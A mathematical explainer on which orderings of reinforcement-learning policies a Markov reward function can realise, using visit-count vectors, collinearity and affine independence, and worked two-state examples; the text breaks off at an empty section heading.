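# Can a reward function put any set of policies in any order?

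## What it means for a reward function to order policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A learning algorithm looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total on average. Since every policy earns some average total, a reward function ranks all policies from worst to best, with ties where two totals are equal, though people mostly think of it as a way to single out the best one.

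Conversely, suppose a designer already knows how three particular policies should rank, with no ties. Is there always a reward function whose average totals put them in that order?

A reward function can put some sets of policies in any order, but not all sets. Which orders are possible depends on how often each policy takes each action in each state, with early visits counting for more than late ones. These frequencies, called the policy's visit counts, are the coordinates of a point in space. For three policies, if the points do not lie on one straight line, reward functions can produce all six strict orders. If the points do lie on one line, reward functions can produce at most two of the six.

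The clearest example of an ordering that no reward function can produce has a single state and two actions, left and right. One policy always goes left, another always goes right, and the third tosses a fair coin at every step. Whatever the rewards for left and right, the coin-tosser's reward is on average exactly halfway between those of the other two. So it comes second, or all three tie, and no choice of rewards puts it first or last on its own. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the same point with rock, paper, scissors, where no ordinary reward function makes playing the three moves with equal probability the only optimal policy. If the even mix gets the maximum reward on average, then always playing rock must get it as well.

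### Where the question comes from

Behind the question stands the reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace to a 2004 statement by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Put that way, the hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute, because it leaves open what a goal is. (Bowling and colleagues later worked out the axioms that preferences must satisfy for it to hold.)

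*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea of ordering policies precise. In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. The paper defines a task in three ways, one of which is an ordering of policies. It uses a small textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square to show why Alice might want a whole ordering and not just a best policy. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" describes the best behaviour, but it treats an agent that walks straight into the fire the same as one that never leaves the start square. Alice may mind the first much more, and an ordering can record that. The paper also proves that in some environments no reward function produces certain orderings, at least if the reward can't depend on history.

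*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) is about what happens when an agent optimises an imperfect stand-in for the reward its designer cares about. To show which rankings can disagree with which, it includes a diagram of every possible ordering of three policies a, b and c, with the caveat that in general these orderings "might not all be representable". They are all representable in the paper's one example, a three-armed bandit with a single state and three actions, where each policy always takes a different action. The designer can set the three payoffs separately, so any order is possible. With the coin-tosser, the designer cannot set the third payoff separately. The paper does not explain what separates the two cases in general, but the tools it sets up are enough to find out.

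### Environments, policies and returns

From here on, an environment is a finite Markov decision process without its reward function. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.

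A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise. Abel and colleagues order only deterministic policies. The mathematics below does not need that restriction, which would exclude the coin-tosser.

A Markov reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. It may also depend on the next state s′, but in a fixed environment this doesn't allow any new orderings of policies. Skalse and colleagues replace R(s, a, s′) with its average over the possible next states, which leaves every policy's average total reward unchanged. A Markov reward may not depend on earlier history. It can reward an agent for turning left at a junction, but that reward can't depend on which way the agent turned last time unless the state records the last turn.

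Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward at step t, counting from zero, enters the total with weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.5 the first reward counts in full, the second counts half and the third a quarter, so the total stays finite even if the process never ends. The expected return of a policy is the average of this discounted total:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

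Here s₀ is the state at step zero, a₀ is the action taken there, and so on. The average is over the random starting state, the random transitions and any random choices the policy makes.

A reward function realises an ordering of policies when their expected returns are in exactly that order. The size of the gaps between returns does not matter. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number can change the gaps but not the order.

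Measuring returns from the start distribution is a harmless choice. Abel and colleagues use a single fixed start state and point out that this covers the general case, because one can add a new initial state where every action leads to the desired starting distribution. If the new state gives no reward, every return is multiplied by γ, and the order stays the same as long as γ is not zero. They also set aside reward's role in guiding learning, as this section does. A reward function can put three policies in the right order and still be hard to learn from, for example because it gives rewards too rarely for the agent to identify what it did right.

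### Visit counts and the identity J = R · F

The definition of J mixes together what the designer controls, the rewards, and what the environment and the policy fix between them. Visit counts pull these apart. For each state s and action a, let

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, where each time at step t counts as γᵗ. A policy has one such number for every state and action, and F is the vector of these numbers.

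To connect F with the return, look at a single step. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability of being in s and taking a, times R(s, a). Weight that by γᵗ and add up the steps:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

R(s, a) does not depend on t. Summing over time first therefore lets it come out in front, and what remains behind it is F(s, a):

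J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) F(s, a) = R · F

The expected return is the dot product of the reward vector and the visit-count vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Changing the order of the two sums is valid because there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1.

Policy π′ ranks above policy π exactly when R · (F′ − F) is positive, where R is the vector of rewards and F′ and F are the policies' visit counts. This condition is linear in the rewards, however complicated the environment. A strict order of three policies is therefore a pair of linear inequalities, and the order is possible exactly when some choice of rewards satisfies both.

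Two policies with the same visit counts therefore also tie under every reward function, even if they choose different actions in some state. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. If a set of three policies includes such a pair, all three points lie on one line, because two of them coincide.

The entries of F always add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes exactly one action at each step. Adding a constant c to every reward therefore changes every return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), and doesn't change the order of the policies.

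### A two-state example

Skalse and colleagues use an environment small enough to work through by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1, from either state. The process starts in each state with probability one half, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are named by the actions they take in states 0 and 1, in that order, so π₀₁ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1.

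The policy π₀₀ takes action 0 in either starting state, so step zero adds 0.5 to each of the counts for (state 0, action 0) and (state 1, action 0). From then on it stays in state 0 and keeps taking action 0. Those later steps have weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add 1 to the first count. The first count is therefore 1.5, and the second is 0.5.

Policy π₀₁ always stays in its starting state. Half the time it starts in state 0 and takes action 0 forever. The total weight is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and half of that is 1. The other half of the time it starts in state 1 and takes action 1 forever, which gives another 1.

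Policy π₁₀ switches state at every step. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, so it remains equally likely to be in either state at every step. It takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, so each of these state-action pairs gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Policy π₁₁ mirrors π₀₀. It takes action 1 from the starting state, then stays in state 1, which gives 0.5 for (state 0, action 1) and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for (state 1, action 1).

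| Policy | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π₀₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π₁₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| π₁₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to 2, as it should with γ = 0.5. These counts depend a good deal on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the same reasoning gives π₀₀ the counts (9.5, 0, 0.5, 0), because the single step it may spend in state 1 is now small compared with the many steps it spends in state 0.

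We can compute each policy's return from the table without simulating anything. Skalse and colleagues use the rewards R = (0, 3, 2, 1), in the order of the columns. The returns are then 1 for π₀₀, 1 for π₀₁, 5 for π₁₀ and 3 for π₁₁. Following π₁₀ step by step gives the same return. Starting in state 0, the agent collects 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, which sums to 16/3 after discounting. Starting in state 1, it collects 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, which sums to 14/3. The average is 5.

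These rewards leave π₀₀ and π₀₁ tied. Lowering the first entry from 0 to −1 breaks the tie, because it reduces π₀₀'s return by 1.5, to −0.5, and π₀₁'s by 1, to 0. The other two policies never take action 0 in state 0, so their returns do not change. The new rewards realise the strict order π₀₀ < π₀₁ < π₁₁ < π₁₀.

Skalse and colleagues show that any policy is optimal under a reward function that gives a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. For π₁₀, that function is R = (−1, 0, 0, −1). The return of π₁₀ is then 0, while π₀₀, π₀₁ and π₁₁ earn −1.5, −2 and −1.5. This choice of R therefore also ranks π₀₁ last and ties π₀₀ with π₁₁, whether or not the designer wanted that.

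A full order requires more. For example, suppose we want π₀₀ < π₀₁ < π₁₀. Subtracting rows of the table shows that π₀₀ < π₀₁ exactly when R(1, 1) exceeds the average of R(0, 0) and R(1, 0), and that π₀₁ < π₁₀ exactly when R(0, 1) + R(1, 0) exceeds R(0, 0) + R(1, 1). The rewards (0, 2, 0, 1) meet both conditions and give the three policies returns of 0, 1 and 2.

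## Ordering three policies: when every order is possible

The rewards (0, 2, 0, 1) put π₀₀, π₀₁ and π₁₀ in one particular order. Other rewards produce each of the remaining five orders, because the visit counts of these policies do not lie on one line. The full result, for any three policies in any environment, has three cases:

- If the three visit-count vectors are not collinear, reward functions can realise all six strict orders.
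- If the vectors are distinct but collinear, reward functions can realise exactly two strict orders, each the reverse of the other. The policy whose vector lies between the other two comes second in both.
- If two or more of the vectors coincide, no reward function realises a strict order.

Policies with the same visit-count vector tie under every reward function. When the three vectors are not collinear, every order is possible, and this can be proved in two ways. One is a calculation of rewards that produce a given order, and the other is a picture showing how large a range of reward functions produces each order.

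### Solving for the gaps between returns

Number the policies π₁, π₂ and π₃ from worst to best in the order the designer wants, and call their visit counts F₁, F₂ and F₃. The designer chooses how far apart the returns should be, say p between π₁ and π₂ and q between π₂ and π₃, both positive. With u = F₂ − F₁ and v = F₃ − F₂, the identity J = R · F gives two equations for the rewards:

R · u = p and R · v = q

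These equations can conflict only if u and v are parallel. If v = 2u, for example, then R · v is twice R · u whatever the rewards are, so the designer cannot choose q separately from p. If v = −2u, the two gaps always have opposite signs, which rules out the order. Since u leads from F₁ to F₂ and v leads from F₂ to F₃, the two are parallel exactly when the three points lie on one line.

When they are not parallel, there is a solution of the form R = xu + yv. Substituting this into the two equations leaves two unknowns, x and y:

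x(u · u) + y(u · v) = p

x(u · v) + y(v · v) = q

This system has exactly one solution unless its determinant, (u · u)(v · v) − (u · v)², is zero. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram with sides u and v, so it is zero only if u and v are parallel. If they are not parallel, the designer can solve for x and y for any p and q. The argument does not depend on which policy comes first, so it covers all six orders.

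It also proves more than the theorem asks for. The designer can choose the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs. Adding a constant to every reward then moves all three returns up or down together, so the designer can give the three policies any three returns at all. (If the policies are nearly collinear, the determinant is close to zero and the rewards may have to be very large.)

As an example, take π₀₁, π₀₀ and π₁₁ from the two-state environment, and suppose the designer wants them to have returns of 2, 1 and 0. The table of visit counts gives three equations:

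J(π₀₁) = R(0, 0) + R(1, 1) = 2

J(π₀₀) = 1.5 R(0, 0) + 0.5 R(1, 0) = 1

J(π₁₁) = 0.5 R(0, 1) + 1.5 R(1, 1) = 0

The three equations have four unknowns, so the designer can pick one freely. Setting R(0, 0) = 1 gives R(1, 1) = 1 from the equation for π₀₁. The equation for π₀₀ becomes 1.5 + 0.5 R(1, 0) = 1, so R(1, 0) = −1. The equation for π₁₁ becomes 0.5 R(0, 1) + 1.5 = 0, so R(0, 1) = −3. In the order of the table's columns, the rewards are (1, −3, −1, 1).

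Starting from R(0, 0) = t instead gives (t, 3t − 6, 2 − 3t, 2 − t), which produces the same three returns for every t. The return of π₁₀, which the designer did not mention, also stays the same, because (3t − 6) + (2 − 3t) = −4. The returns of the other three policies therefore determine the return of π₁₀.

The freedom in t comes from potential shaping, a way of changing rewards that Skalse and colleagues use in their proofs. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any path, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀) at the start. If Φ averages zero over the starting states, no policy's return changes. Raising t by 1 in the example is the same as shaping with Φ(0) = −2 and Φ(1) = 2.

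The general recipe leads to the same family of rewards. Here u = F(π₀₀) − F(π₁₁) = (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5) and v = F(π₀₁) − F(π₀₀) = (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1), so u · u = 5, v · v = 1.5 and u · v = −2.5. For gaps of 1 between successive returns, the equations are 5x − 2.5y = 1 and −2.5x + 1.5y = 1, which give x = 3.2 and y = 6. The rewards 3.2u + 6v are (1.8, −1.6, −1.4, 1.2), and the returns are 3, 2 and 1. Because γ = 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers each return by 1, which gives the member of the family with t = 1.3.

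### Turning the reward

Three points that are not collinear lie in exactly one plane, even in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The reward vector R can be split into a part parallel to that plane and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same amount to all three returns, so it doesn't affect their order. The parallel part is an arrow in the plane, and the policies rank by how far their points lie along its direction. A longer arrow widens the gaps between the returns but doesn't change the order, so the order depends only on the arrow's direction, which the designer can choose freely.

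As the arrow turns through a full circle, each pair of policies ties twice, when the arrow is perpendicular to the side of the triangle that joins their points. No two sides are parallel, so the three pairs tie at six different directions, which divide the circle into six arcs. The order stays the same within an arc, and exactly one pair of policies swaps places each time the arrow passes into the next arc.

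No two of the six arcs have the same order. Going the shorter way round, any two arcs are at most three crossings apart. Three consecutive crossings fall within half a turn, during which the arrow is perpendicular to each side once, so each crossing swaps a different pair of policies. At least one pair is therefore in a different order in the two arcs. Three policies have only six strict orders, so the six arcs include all of them.

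Skalse and colleagues use a similar picture, with four policies, to show that turning a reward function far enough to reverse the order of a pair creates a tie along the way.

The picture also shows what share of the directions produces each order. For π₁ < π₂ < π₃, the arrow must point within 90 degrees of both u and v. If the angle between u and v is θ, these directions span 180° − θ, which is the triangle's angle at the middle policy, π₂. The reverse order has an arc of the same width. The six arcs, two for each possible middle policy, add up to twice the angle sum of a triangle, which is the full 360 degrees.

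In the example above, the triangle is fairly flat. The sides from π₀₁ to the other two points have length √1.5, about 1.22, and the side between π₀₀ and π₁₁ has length √5, about 2.24. The angle at π₀₁ is about 132 degrees, and the other two are about 24 degrees each. The designer's order, π₁₁ < π₀₀ < π₀₁, has π₀₀ in the middle, so it holds for only about 24 of the 360 degrees. The two orders with π₀₁ in the middle together take up about 264 degrees. If the triangle became flatter, the angle at π₀₁ would approach 180 degrees, and the arcs for the other four orders would shrink toward zero.

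### Policies on one line

Suppose the three vectors are distinct and collinear, with F₂ between F₁ and F₃. Then F₂ = (1 − w)F₁ + wF₃ for some weight w strictly between 0 and 1. Taking the dot product with R gives

J(π₂) = (1 − w) J(π₁) + w J(π₃)

A weighted average of two different numbers lies strictly between them. So π₂ comes second unless π₁ and π₃ tie, in which case all three tie. Both orders with π₂ second are possible. With the rewards R = F₃ − F₁, the return of π₃ exceeds that of π₁ by R · R, a sum of squares that is positive because F₃ and F₁ differ. The rewards −R reverse the order.

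*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same for any number of policies whose visit counts are distinct and lie on one line, and uses the result to correct a theorem about proxy rewards. Each policy's return is a fixed starting value plus its position on the line times the dot product of R with the line's direction. If that dot product is positive, returns increase along the line; if it is negative, they decrease, and if it is zero, all the policies tie.

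The smallest example has one state and two actions, a and b, because with one action there is only one policy. The setup is the same as the coin-tosser's, except that all three policies randomise, taking a with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A policy that takes a with probability p has the visit counts (p, 1 − p)/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.5 the three vectors are (0.4, 1.6), (1, 1) and (1.8, 0.2). The middle vector is 4/7 of the first plus 3/7 of the last. If a has a higher reward than b, the order is 0.2 < 0.5 < 0.9. If b has the higher reward, the order is reversed, and if the rewards are equal, all three policies tie. No Markov reward function puts the 0.5 policy first or last on its own, although a reward that depended on earlier actions could.

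The same problem can occur in a much larger environment. Suppose three policies agree everywhere except in one state, z, where they take a with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and otherwise take b. Even if the environment has thousands of other states and the choice between a and b affects everything that happens afterwards, the policies' visit counts are still collinear, or identical if the policies never reach z.

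To prove this, we split the agent's path at each visit to z. Let B be the visit counts from before the first arrival at z, and let d be the average discount weight at that arrival, counting zero if the agent never gets there. Let G_a be the average visit counts from when the agent takes a in z until it next returns to z, if it ever does, including the action a itself and with discounting restarted when it takes a. Let g_a be the average discount weight at that return. Define G_b and g_b in the same way for action b. Since the three policies agree outside z, these quantities are the same for all of them.

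Write x for the visit count of (z, a) and y for that of (z, b). Then

F = B + xG_a + yG_b

x + y = d + g_a x + g_b y

The equation for F adds up the pieces of the path. The other equation counts visits to z, each of which is the first arrival or a return after an earlier a or b. It rearranges to (1 − g_a)x + (1 − g_b)y = d, a straight line in x and y. F depends linearly on x and y, so the possible vectors F also lie on a line. The mixing probability p determines only the position on that line, through the condition x = p(x + y). If d = 0, x and y are both zero and every p gives the same vector, B. If d is positive, different values of p give different points.

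The position on the line is not p itself. Measured from the policy that always takes b in z towards the policy that always takes a, it is

w = p(1 − g_a) / [p(1 − g_a) + (1 − p)(1 − g_b)]

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) derives this weight as a ratio of determinants. The weight w can be far from p, as in an example from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019). One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the other gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. Never leaving has a value of 0, and leaving at once has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, a policy that leaves with probability 0.5 at each step has a value of 0.5/0.55, so w is about 0.91. It is this high because the agent rarely stays for long. But w always rises with p, so the policy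 with the middle probability always has the middle position.

The restriction to two actions matters because, with three actions in a state, the visit counts can form a triangle, as they do for the three policies in the three-armed bandit. Dadashi and colleagues have a line theorem that holds for any number of actions, but it concerns expected returns under one fixed reward function. If policies agree on all but one state, the lists of their expected returns from each starting state lie on a line. This does not restrict how another reward function could order the policies.

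Mixtures are another source of collinear policies. A mixture picks π with probability 1 − λ or π′ with probability λ at the start, then follows that policy throughout. At every step, the probability of being in a given state and taking a given action is the weighted average of the probabilities under π and π′. Adding these up over the steps gives the mixture's visit counts, (1 − λ)F + λF′. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) uses the same form. This point lies on the line between F and F′, so no Markov reward function can rank a mixture above both of its component policies or below both.

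Tossing a coin at every step is generally not the same as tossing it once at the start. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway, where an agent can either pick a direction and stick with it or choose between left and right again at each step. In the two-state environment, tossing a fair coin once to choose between π₀₀ and π₁₁ gives the visit counts (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). Tossing it at every step to choose between actions 0 and 1 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is not on the line between π₀₀ and π₁₁. A designer can therefore rank the policy that tosses at every step anywhere relative to those two, including first. But its visit counts are halfway between those of π₀₁ and π₁₀, so it can only rank between those two policies or tie with both, which is hard to see from a description of the policies alone.

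### Why deterministic policies are never collinear

All the collinear examples so far include a policy that randomises. Three deterministic policies with distinct visit counts are never collinear. The proof uses a reward function from Skalse and colleagues that gives 0 for a policy's own actions and −1 for all others.

Let π be deterministic. Under its own reward function, π has a return of 0. Each time another policy takes an action that π would not take, this lowers its return, so its return is at most 0. Its return equals 0 only if it takes the same action as π in every state it reaches. It then moves through the environment with the same probabilities as π, so it has the same visit counts. Every policy with different visit counts therefore has a negative return.

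If three deterministic policies have distinct visit counts, those visit counts never lie on one line. If they did, with π₂ in the middle, J(π₂) would be a weighted average of J(π₁) and J(π₃). But under the reward function built for π₂, J(π₂) is 0 and both J(π₁) and J(π₃) are negative, and an average of two negative numbers cannot be 0. The argument doesn't require π₁ and π₃ to be deterministic, so a deterministic policy never lies strictly between two policies of any kind.

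*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from the zeros in the visit counts, which are easy to check by eye. Visit counts are never negative, so a positively weighted average of two visit-count vectors is zero only where both vectors are zero. In the table for the two-state environment, π₀₀ has zeros in the second and fourth columns. No other row has zeros in both columns, so π₀₀ cannot be an average of two other rows. The same argument applies to each of the other three policies.

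Skalse and colleagues add that a deterministic policy is the only optimal policy under the reward function built for it. This is slightly too strong. Only its visit counts are optimal, but another policy can have the same visit counts if the two differ only in states that neither visits. For example, if the two-state environment always starts in state 0, π₀₀ and π₀₁ both have the visit counts (2, 0, 0, 0), so both are optimal under the reward function built for π₀₀. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) classes tasks that treat two such policies differently as inconsistent and excludes them.

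For stochastic policies, the claim that any policy can be made optimal is true but much weaker. The reward function gives 0 to every action that the policy takes with positive probability, so all policies that take only those actions are optimal too. If the policy takes every action with positive probability in every state, the reward function is zero everywhere and all policies tie.

Behind these results is the shape of the set of all achievable visit counts. A vector F with no negative entries belongs to this set exactly when it satisfies one equation for each state s:

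Σₐ F(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) F(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side counts the same visits by how the agent got there, by starting in s or by moving there from some state. For π₀₀ and state 0 in the original two-state example, the equation reads 1.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.5). Milosevic and Scherf explain that because the equations are linear, the set is a convex polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions.

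A corner of a polytope is a point at which some linear function has its only maximum. The reward function built for a deterministic policy is such a function, so the visit counts of every deterministic policy are a corner. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* also proves the converse, that every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Every reward function has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so if the maximum occurs at only one point, that point must belong to a deterministic policy. The whole set is therefore the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states, which means that the visit counts of any policy are a weighted average of those of deterministic ones.

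Müller and Montúfar trace this result to work by Derman in 1970. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same match between corners and deterministic policies for undiscounted long-run averages, in environments where every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

A designer can choose a reward function that puts any two or three deterministic policies in any order, as long as their visit counts are all different. This is possible because the visit counts of deterministic policies are corners of a convex polytope, and no line passes through three corners of a convex polytope.

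## Four or more policies: how many orders are possible

A plane, unlike a line, can pass through four or more corners of a convex polytope. In the two-state environment, the visit counts of all four deterministic policies lie in one plane. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orders of these policies, even though they can put any three of the four in any order.

Reward functions can put a finite set of policies in every strict order if and only if the policies' visit-count vectors are affinely independent. This means that no vector, treated as a point, lies in the flat space (a line, a plane and so on) spanned by the others. Three points are affinely independent if no line contains them all, which is the earlier condition for three policies. Four points are affinely independent if no plane contains them all.

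### Proof of the general rule

Suppose first that the vectors are affinely independent. We number the n policies from worst to best in the order the designer wants, and let u₁ = F₂ − F₁, u₂ = F₃ − F₂ and so on. The designer chooses positive gaps p₁, …, pₙ₋₁ between each policy and the next, and needs rewards R with R · uᵢ = pᵢ for every i. As with three policies, we look for a solution of the form R = x₁u₁ + … + xₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁, which gives n − 1 equations in n − 1 unknowns.

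Such a system has exactly one solution for every choice of gaps, unless some values of x, not all zero, make every gap zero. If such values existed, every R · uᵢ would be zero, so R · R = x₁(R · u₁) + … + xₙ₋₁(R · uₙ₋₁) would be zero and R would be the zero vector. One of the u's would then be a combination of the others, which is impossible because the points are affinely independent. The designer can therefore choose any gaps, whichever policy comes first. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, state more generally that a plane sweeping through affinely independent points can meet them in any order, if it sweeps in the right direction.

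Now suppose that one vector does lie in the flat space spanned by the others. It is then a combination of them with weights that add up to 1, some of which may be negative. Moving everything to one side gives coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, with

c₁F₁ + … + cₙFₙ = 0 and c₁ + … + cₙ = 0

Taking the dot product with R gives c₁J(π₁) + … + cₙJ(πₙ) = 0, which holds for every reward function. Since the coefficients add up to zero, some are positive and some are negative. Moving the negative terms to the right and dividing both sides by the sum of the positive coefficients gives two equal weighted averages of returns. If every policy on the left had a higher return than every policy on the right, the left average would be higher. So no reward function ranks all the policies with positive coefficients above all those with negative ones, or the reverse.

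With p policies on the left and q on the right, this rules out a fraction 2 · p! · q!/(p + q)! of all orders. For three distinct policies on a line, with one policy against two, the fraction is two thirds, the same four of the six orders as before. Four policies in a plane, with no three on a line, can split two against two, which rules out 8 of the 24 orders, or one against three, which rules out 12. The sizes of the coefficients can rule out more orders, as they do in the two-state example.

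### A ceiling on the number of policies

The equations that describe achievable visit counts also limit how many policies can be affinely independent. With |S| states and |A| actions, a visit-count vector has |S||A| entries and satisfies one equation for each state. None of these equations follows from the others, so the vectors lie in a flat space of |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A flat space of D dimensions holds at most D + 1 affinely independent points, so reward functions can put at most |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 policies in every order.

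Skalse and colleagues get the same dimension by starting from the reward function. It has |S||A| degrees of freedom, but not all of them affect how it orders policies. Potential shaping, which leaves every return unchanged, accounts for |S| − 1 of them, and adding a constant to every reward accounts for one more. In the two-state environment, only two of the four degrees of freedom affect the order.

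Some sets of the maximum size can be put in any order. One such set contains a deterministic policy that reaches every state, plus every policy that differs from it only in the action taken in one state. There are |S|(|A| − 1) such changes, so the set has |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 policies, which is the maximum. If every action of the original policy has reward 0, its return is 0. A policy that takes a different action a in state s then has a return of R(s, a) times its visit count for that pair. The visit count is positive and no other policy in the set takes a in s, so the designer can set this return to any value by choosing R(s, a), without changing the other returns. In the two-state example, with π₀₀ as the original policy, the rewards (0, r, 0, q) give π₀₀ a return of 0, π₁₀ a return of r and π₀₁ a return of q.

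But some sets of that size cannot be put in every order. With three states and two actions, the maximum is four policies, but the four deterministic policies that take action 0 in the first state all have a visit count of zero for action 1 there. This extra equation confines their visit counts to a plane, so some of their orders are impossible.

The number of deterministic policies, |A|^|S|, grows much faster than the ceiling, |S|(|A| − 1) + 1. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and reward functions can put at most 11 of them in every order. With ten states and four actions, there are 1,048,576, and the ceiling is 31. The two numbers are equal in a bandit, which has one state and as many deterministic policies as actions. With at least two states and at least two actions, |A|^|S| is always larger, by Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + x)ⁿ > 1 + nx with x =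 |A| − 1 and n = |S|. Every such environment therefore has at least one strict order of the deterministic policies that no reward function can produce.

### The two-state example in full

The ceiling for two states and two actions is three, so the four deterministic policies must satisfy a dependence. To find it, give π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₀ and π₁₁ the coefficients a, b, c and d, and require each column of the table of visit counts to add up to zero:

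1.5a + b = 0

c + 0.5d = 0

0.5a + c = 0

b + 1.5d = 0

With a = 1, the solution is b = −1.5, c = −0.5 and d = 1, and every other solution is a multiple of this one. Under every reward function, then,

J(π₀₀) + J(π₁₁) = 1.5 J(π₀₁) + 0.5 J(π₁₀)

The four policies are deterministic and have distinct visit counts, so reward functions can still produce all six orders of any three of them. A designer who checked an order of all four policies by looking at three at a time would therefore find no problem, even if no reward function produces that order.

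Dividing the equation by 2 turns each side into the return of a mixture of two policies. Tossing a fair coin once to choose between π₀₀ and π₁₁ gives the same visit counts, (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), as choosing π₀₁ with probability 3/4 and π₁₀ with probability 1/4. The four policies' visit counts are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross at this point.

Let m be the return at the crossing, and suppose that π₁₁ ranks above π₀₀. Their returns are then m + h and m − h for some positive h. Write the return of π₀₁ as m + th, where t can be any number. The return of π₁₀ must be m − 3th, because three quarters of th and one quarter of −3th have to cancel. The order of the four policies therefore depends only on t. As t falls, the order changes whenever two of the numbers 1, −1, t and −3t coincide, which happens at t = 1, 1/3, 0, −1/3 and −1. This gives six orders, and the rewards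 (0, r, 0, q) produce all of them:

| Value of t | Order, best first | Example rewards | Returns of π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₀, π₁₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | π₀₁ > π₁₁ > π₀₀ > π₁₀ | (0, −2, 0, 1) | 0, 1, −2, 0.5 |
| 1/3 to 1 | π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₀₀ > π₁₀ | (0, −1, 0, 2) | 0, 2, −1, 2.5 |
| 0 to 1/3 | π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₁₀ > π₀₀ | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0, 2, 1, 3.5 |
| −1/3 to 0 | π₁₁ > π₁₀ > π₀₁ > π₀₀ | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 2, 2.5 |
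| −1 to −1/3 | π₁₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₀₀ | (0, 4, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 4, 3.5 |
| below −1 | π₁₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₀ > π₀₁ | (0, 5, 0, −1) | 0, −1, 5, 1 |

Changing the sign of every reward reverses the order of the policies, so the orders with π₀₀ above π₁₁ are the reverses of those already counted. This gives 12 possible orders in total. Skalse and colleagues found the same number with a program that lists the orders a reward function can represent.

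Eight of the 12 impossible orders put π₀₀ and π₁₁ both above or both below the other two policies. The remaining four are π₀₁ > π₁₁ > π₁₀ > π₀₀, π₁₁ > π₁₀ > π₀₀ > π₀₁, and the reverse of each. These four are impossible because the return of π₁₀ is always three times as far from m as the return of π₀₁, so when π₀₁ falls outside the range between π₀₀ and π₁₁, π₁₀ must also fall outside it.

For a general discount factor, the same calculation gives

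J(π₀₀) + J(π₁₁) = (1 + γ) J(π₀₁) + (1 − γ) J(π₁₀)

With γ = 0.9, π₁₀ is 19 times as far from m as π₀₁. This shifts the values of t at which the order changes, but the list of orders is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the first action counts, and the two coefficients on the right are equal. The points then form a parallelogram, with π₀₁ and π₁₀ equally far from m on opposite sides. The second and fifth orders in the table disappear along with their reversals, which leaves eight orders.

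### Counting orders in a plane

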